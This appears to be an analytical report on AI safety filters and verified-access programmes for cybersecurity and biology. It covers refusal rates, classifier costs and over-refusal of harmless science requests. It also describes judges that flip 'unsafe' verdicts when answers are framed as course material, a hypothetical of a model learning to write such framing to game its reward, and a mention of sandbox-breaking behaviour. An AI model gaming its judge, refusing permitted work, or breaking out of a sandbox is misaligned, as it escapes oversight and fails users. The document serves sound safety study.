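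In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, nobody found a method that reliably drew detailed answers to all the test questions.

### Wrongful refusals and computing costs

The table lists the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, newest first. Costs are relative to their version of the previous generation, not to the cost of running the main model.

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
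|---|---|---|
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |
| Two-stage classifiers without probe | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |

The final system is more than 40 times cheaper than the single-exchange classifier. It was also the hardest to defeat in testing, though it refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be lower than the overall refusal rate.

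*Constitutional Classifiers* reported in 2025 that its filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38%, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The reduction is about a third when compared with the 0.073% they measured for the previous generation. The 0.38% also came from only 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

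If the previous generation still added 23.7% to the model's running cost, the final system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two papers may not describe identical systems.

The refusal rate for all traffic can be low even when filters block many harmless scientific requests. In the 2025 tests, the filters blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations that the model itself hadn't refused, about nine times the increase in refusals for general traffic. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic, filters could refuse up to 5% of chemistry conversations with an overall refusal rate of only 0.05%. The 2026 comparison gives no separate rate for science, but the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Claude models also refused many harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*.

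### When a general answer is too thin

A toxicologist may need the detail that a safe completion leaves out. A well-written overview could be no more useful to her than a refusal, and she might waste time before noticing what is missing.

Part of the reply is that the overview should inconvenience her less than a refusal would. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 identified the details it was withholding and referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data. A specialist can consult those sources, and a student can still learn something from the overview.

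But the evidence for greater helpfulness is inconclusive, because Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers with good records on office-type knowledge work rather than specialists in each subject. A reviewer who doesn't know toxicology can't easily tell whether an answer is detailed enough for a toxicologist. A public chatbot probably has to accept this limitation and leave more detailed answers to verified specialist access.

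### When harm builds up over several answers

Several answers may be harmless individually but dangerous together. A judge that scores one answer at a time can miss this, even if it ignores the user's stated purpose.

Withholding some detail can still make a long project much harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simplified model of a process in which every step has to succeed. A person with complete answers has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filters, the person gets a complete answer 60% of the time and otherwise a partial one, which gives a 50% chance. The average chance per step is then

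*0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77*.

Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). People can notice mistakes and try again, so the true reduction could be much smaller. The calculation also assumes that the filter withholds something at each step, so it doesn't apply when every individual answer is harmless.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch some of these cases. OpenAI says that Astra's safety improvements extend to serious situations in which the risk comes from the broader context rather than any single request. But if the answers come from separate conversations, the provider needs account-level review to connect them.

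### Judges that respond to style

Both designs base the decision on a model's judgement of text rather than on the user's claim. If that model is lenient toward scholarly writing, the academic exemption persists in its judgements.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) tested whether added text changes the verdicts of eight automated judges on 600 existing answers, half harmful and half refusals. They put a fixed passage before or after each answer but left the answer itself unchanged. One passage presented the answer as university course material. With it, Llama Guard 4, a guardrail model from Meta, changed 34 of its 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts (12.3%) to "safe". Only one verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe", and most of the errors persisted when the researchers repeated the test.

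The same addition changed 0.3% of the verdicts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fewer than changed when the model judged the same text again. The addition changed none of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. So not all judges have this weakness, and a provider can choose one that doesn't.

The effect may come partly from the addition's claim about who will use the material, and not only from its scholarly style. Additions that changed only the tone had much smaller effects, averaging 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Length is an unlikely explanation, since a longer disclaimer changed only 2.2% of that model's verdicts. The harmful answers came from old models, and the study didn't include the largest current judges.

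Earlier research also found that style affects judges' decisions, but formal prose wasn't the main problem. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting answers as stories increased three judges' miss rates for harmful answers by 12 to 24 percentage points, while a formal news style had neutral or mixed effects. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that an apologetic opening shifted the preferences of 9 of 11 judges by more than 2%, and some by more than 10%.

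Answers on professional subjects may be especially hard to judge. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that models were unreliable judges of advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognising overt harm such as violence. The models' consistency also varied with language and style.

A lenient judge could do more damage during training than in a filter. Suppose a dangerous answer has a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.2. If a scholarly introduction raised the safety score to 0.6, the reward would triple. Reinforcement learning could then teach the model to write such introductions even when no user asked for one.

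There is no direct evidence that this happened to GPT-5. Human reviewers rated its answers safer than o3's, which makes a large error of this kind less likely, although style can sway people too.

Clearer instructions can help when a general warning isn't enough. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, another addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, even though the grading prompt told the model to judge content rather than tone. That fell to 1.7% when the prompt told it to ignore tone and framing and look for usable harmful content. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only a judge's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points.

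Before using the judge in training, a laboratory can run a frame comparison to test for the problem. It should repeat the test on the trained model's own answers, because those may contain introductions that the model learned to write because the judge rewarded them.

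## Verified access instead of claimed credentials

A user can type a false job title into a chatbot in seconds, but faking a passport, a company registration and a record of published security research takes much longer. Providers can therefore apply a more lenient filter to people and institutions they have checked. For example, a verified penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, gets the lenient filter, while anyone else who sends the same words gets the strict one.

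With verified access, the filter's verdict depends on the account's access level, *a*, as well as on the content and the frame. Rewording a request doesn't change *a*, so a requester can't get the verified users' setting that way. Verified and unverified users still get different verdicts on the same content, on the grounds that verified users are less likely to misuse the answer.

### From application to withdrawal

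Suppose a small firm that tests corporate networks wants Claude's help with exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the procedure as of early December 2026. An administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and describes its work. A firm without recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide evidence of recent work, such as a client reference, and attest that it runs background checks and uses logins that resist phishing.

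Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. If the firm already qualifies for a lower tier, it gets that tier while it waits. After approval, the administrator switches on the new filter setting for a workspace and adds up to 75 people from the team named in the application. This approval covers only the firm's own systems. Because the firm's business is testing other people's systems, it needs a second approval for a service in which its staff run the model and clients receive only finished work.

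Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default people review the automated safety flags. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported a mandatory 30-day retention period for those two models. Some organisations are exempt from retention, which presumably makes any misuse by them harder to trace. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

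These checks establish who the firm is, but not whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but the filter still relies on their unverified claim that this happened.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is available to the public, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Version 5.1 of each was current in October. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors with the same arrangement.

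Fable blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Blocked biology requests still go to Opus 5, and blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm that, because a filter that misses more harmful requests also blocks less.

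On 6 October, Anthropic combined two earlier programmes. Project Glasswing had given selected organisations access to Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program had loosened the filters on other Claude models. The new programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | None by default |
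| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 per organisation |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 per organisation |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay in place.

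Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The model attempted 10 multistage cyber operations five times each. With the public safeguards, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, it blocked none, and the model completed 34.

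That is a success rate of 68%, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a rate of 67.6% without safeguards. Red Team Access practically removes the filter for these operations, so safety depends on admitting the right people and noticing misuse afterwards.

The Defense result is harder to interpret. Defense Access doesn't cover offensive operations, so most of the 46 blocks were probably correct and the four successes may have been errors. The test apparently included no ordinary defensive work, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or Youden's J. Anthropic warns members that its safeguards may still block work their tier allows.

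The number of people with access is unclear. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported its expansion in the summer. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a total for the combined programme.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration.

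By the end of November, OpenAI had only partly done so. On 21 November, it still limited reduced refusals on Astra to Red customers, while Blue members got them on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. By 30 November, it also offered them on Astra to Blue users whose organisation had Red approval. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so this didn't help independent researchers. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also requires Red approval.

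Organisations with Red access can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model that requires separate approval in addition to Red. Some safeguards apply even with both approvals, and members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved user has to switch them on for a request. This keeps the lenient setting out of routine work. An auditor could also send the same requests from one account with the setting on and off to measure what it changes.

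OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That fits the company's April goal of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as reported by TestingCatalog. Neither figure separates Blue members from Red ones, although the two groups have very different powers.

The main changes to both programmes in late 2026 were:

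| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 October | OpenAI's deadline for individual members to set up a physical security key |
| 6 October | Anthropic combines its programmes into three tiers |
| 5 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Late November | OpenAI extends reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users in Red-approved organisations |
| By early December | Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days; in October its general target was seven business days |
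| 15 December | Anthropic's deadline for Defense members to adopt phishing-resistant logins and give up long-lived access keys |

Both companies were making access easier for defenders while demanding better account security.

### Programmes for biologists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for life sciences depends more heavily on institutions. OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It may also ask for more documents. A vaccine researcher at a medical school should meet these requirements easily, but a historian of biological weapons at the same university might not, because her work isn't biology research.

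In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists to its Opus models. It was developing an access programme for Mythos with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Neither company appears to have published how many biologists it has admitted or turned away.

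### Why a checked credential is harder to exploit

These programmes are much harder for impostors to get into than for honest professionals, who already have most of what the programmes ask for and don't need to forge, buy or steal it.

Verification also makes a ban more effective. In an invented example, a working verified account costs a criminal $2,000. The provider detects 5% of harmful requests after answering them and closes the account when it does. An account then lasts for 20 harmful requests on average, so each request costs the criminal $100. If *C* is the price of an account and *d* the chance of detection per request, the cost per harmful request is

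*C × d* = 2,000 × 0.05 = 100.

With a $1 anonymous account, this cost would fall to five cents. Even if the provider detected 20% of harmful requests, it would rise to only 20 cents. Monitoring therefore deters people much better when accounts are hard to replace.

The average is less reassuring when a single harmful answer is enough, a problem that matters most in biology. The buyer of the $2,000 account has a 95% chance of getting the first harmful answer without detection, and keeps that answer even if the account is later closed.

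### Stolen accounts, shared accounts and insiders

Verified accounts are worth stealing because they give access that ordinary accounts don't. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key, a small device used to confirm that the account's owner is present. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that this disrupts the trade in compromised accounts, since nobody can copy the credential on the device. Yubico sells such keys, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is sound. A member can still lend the key to someone or log in on another person's behalf.

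Software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. Anthropic is phasing these keys out for Defense Access. Its rules for Red Team Access are inconsistent. Members must replace the keys every seven days under the application requirements, but must turn them off under the setup instructions.

If a verified firm connected its account to a public chatbot, every customer would also get the lenient filter without being verified. OpenAI bans customer-facing use of Daybreak and directs companies that want this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires approval for each service and doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model.

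Insiders are harder to guard against because their credentials are genuine. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so Anthropic relies on the employer to know its staff. Red Team Access is stricter, but its background checks depend on the organisation's own attestation.

User limits reduce this risk but do not remove it. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it. A team of 25 would then have about a 2.5% chance of an incident each year, and a team of 75 about 7%. With 5,000 users, the chance would exceed 99%. A large programme should therefore expect some misuse and needs to be able to find it quickly.

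### People without an institution

A security student at a small university in Nigeria who has never reported a vulnerability could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, but she would need a paid plan and evidence of security work. Help Net Security describes eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which is hard to build without good tools. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, so she would need a physical government document. OpenAI would also require her to buy a security key.

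Her university could apply instead, if it has a team that does this work. But Anthropic's decision might depend on the university's country. In October, Anthropic listed an organisation's legal environment among its criteria, along with the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to share access. These are reasonable security concerns, but an honest researcher can't do anything about them.

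The process can work well for individuals with the right evidence. In AppSec Santa (2026), an independent researcher describes running into Claude's block in the morning and getting approval the same afternoon. This is one early success, and people who give up or never apply are less likely to write about it. The companies would need to publish approval rates by country and type of applicant to show whether access is fair.

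Some people could benefit without getting access themselves. Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives open-source projects free security scans from its strongest models. A volunteer who maintains a small program gets a list of its flaws and proposed fixes, and Anthropic doesn't have to trust her with an unrestricted model. The scans wouldn't help the student learn to find flaws herself, and no comparable service seems to exist for biologists.

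### The arguments for wider and tighter access

Security researchers are among those who want wider access. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that some said Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. OpenAI partly agrees. Its cybersecurity action plan includes "democratizing cyber defense", and the company has offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits.

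Anthropic argued for caution when it expanded Glasswing, saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos generally. It wanted to admit more defenders in stages. OpenAI's slow release of Astra's cyber capabilities follows similar reasoning, so the companies differ less than their slogans suggest.

Both companies also sell the tools they restrict. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A small testing firm that fails a review could lose clients to a rival that passed, even if its staff are just as trustworthy.

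The best evidence for the benefits comes from Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count comes from 33 reports by partners who classified their findings differently, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have found with public models. Finding vulnerabilities also doesn't fix them, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

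There seem to be no published figures for misuse by verified users, members removed from either programme, or impostors caught during review, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the checks keep out the right people.

Wide access seems easiest to defend for tiers like Defense Access, where the filter still stopped 92% of the offensive trials. The case for strict admission is much stronger for Red Team Access, where the filter had almost no effect on those trials. It is stronger still for biology, because a software company can patch a flaw after an attack, while a dangerous pathogen has no equally quick remedy.
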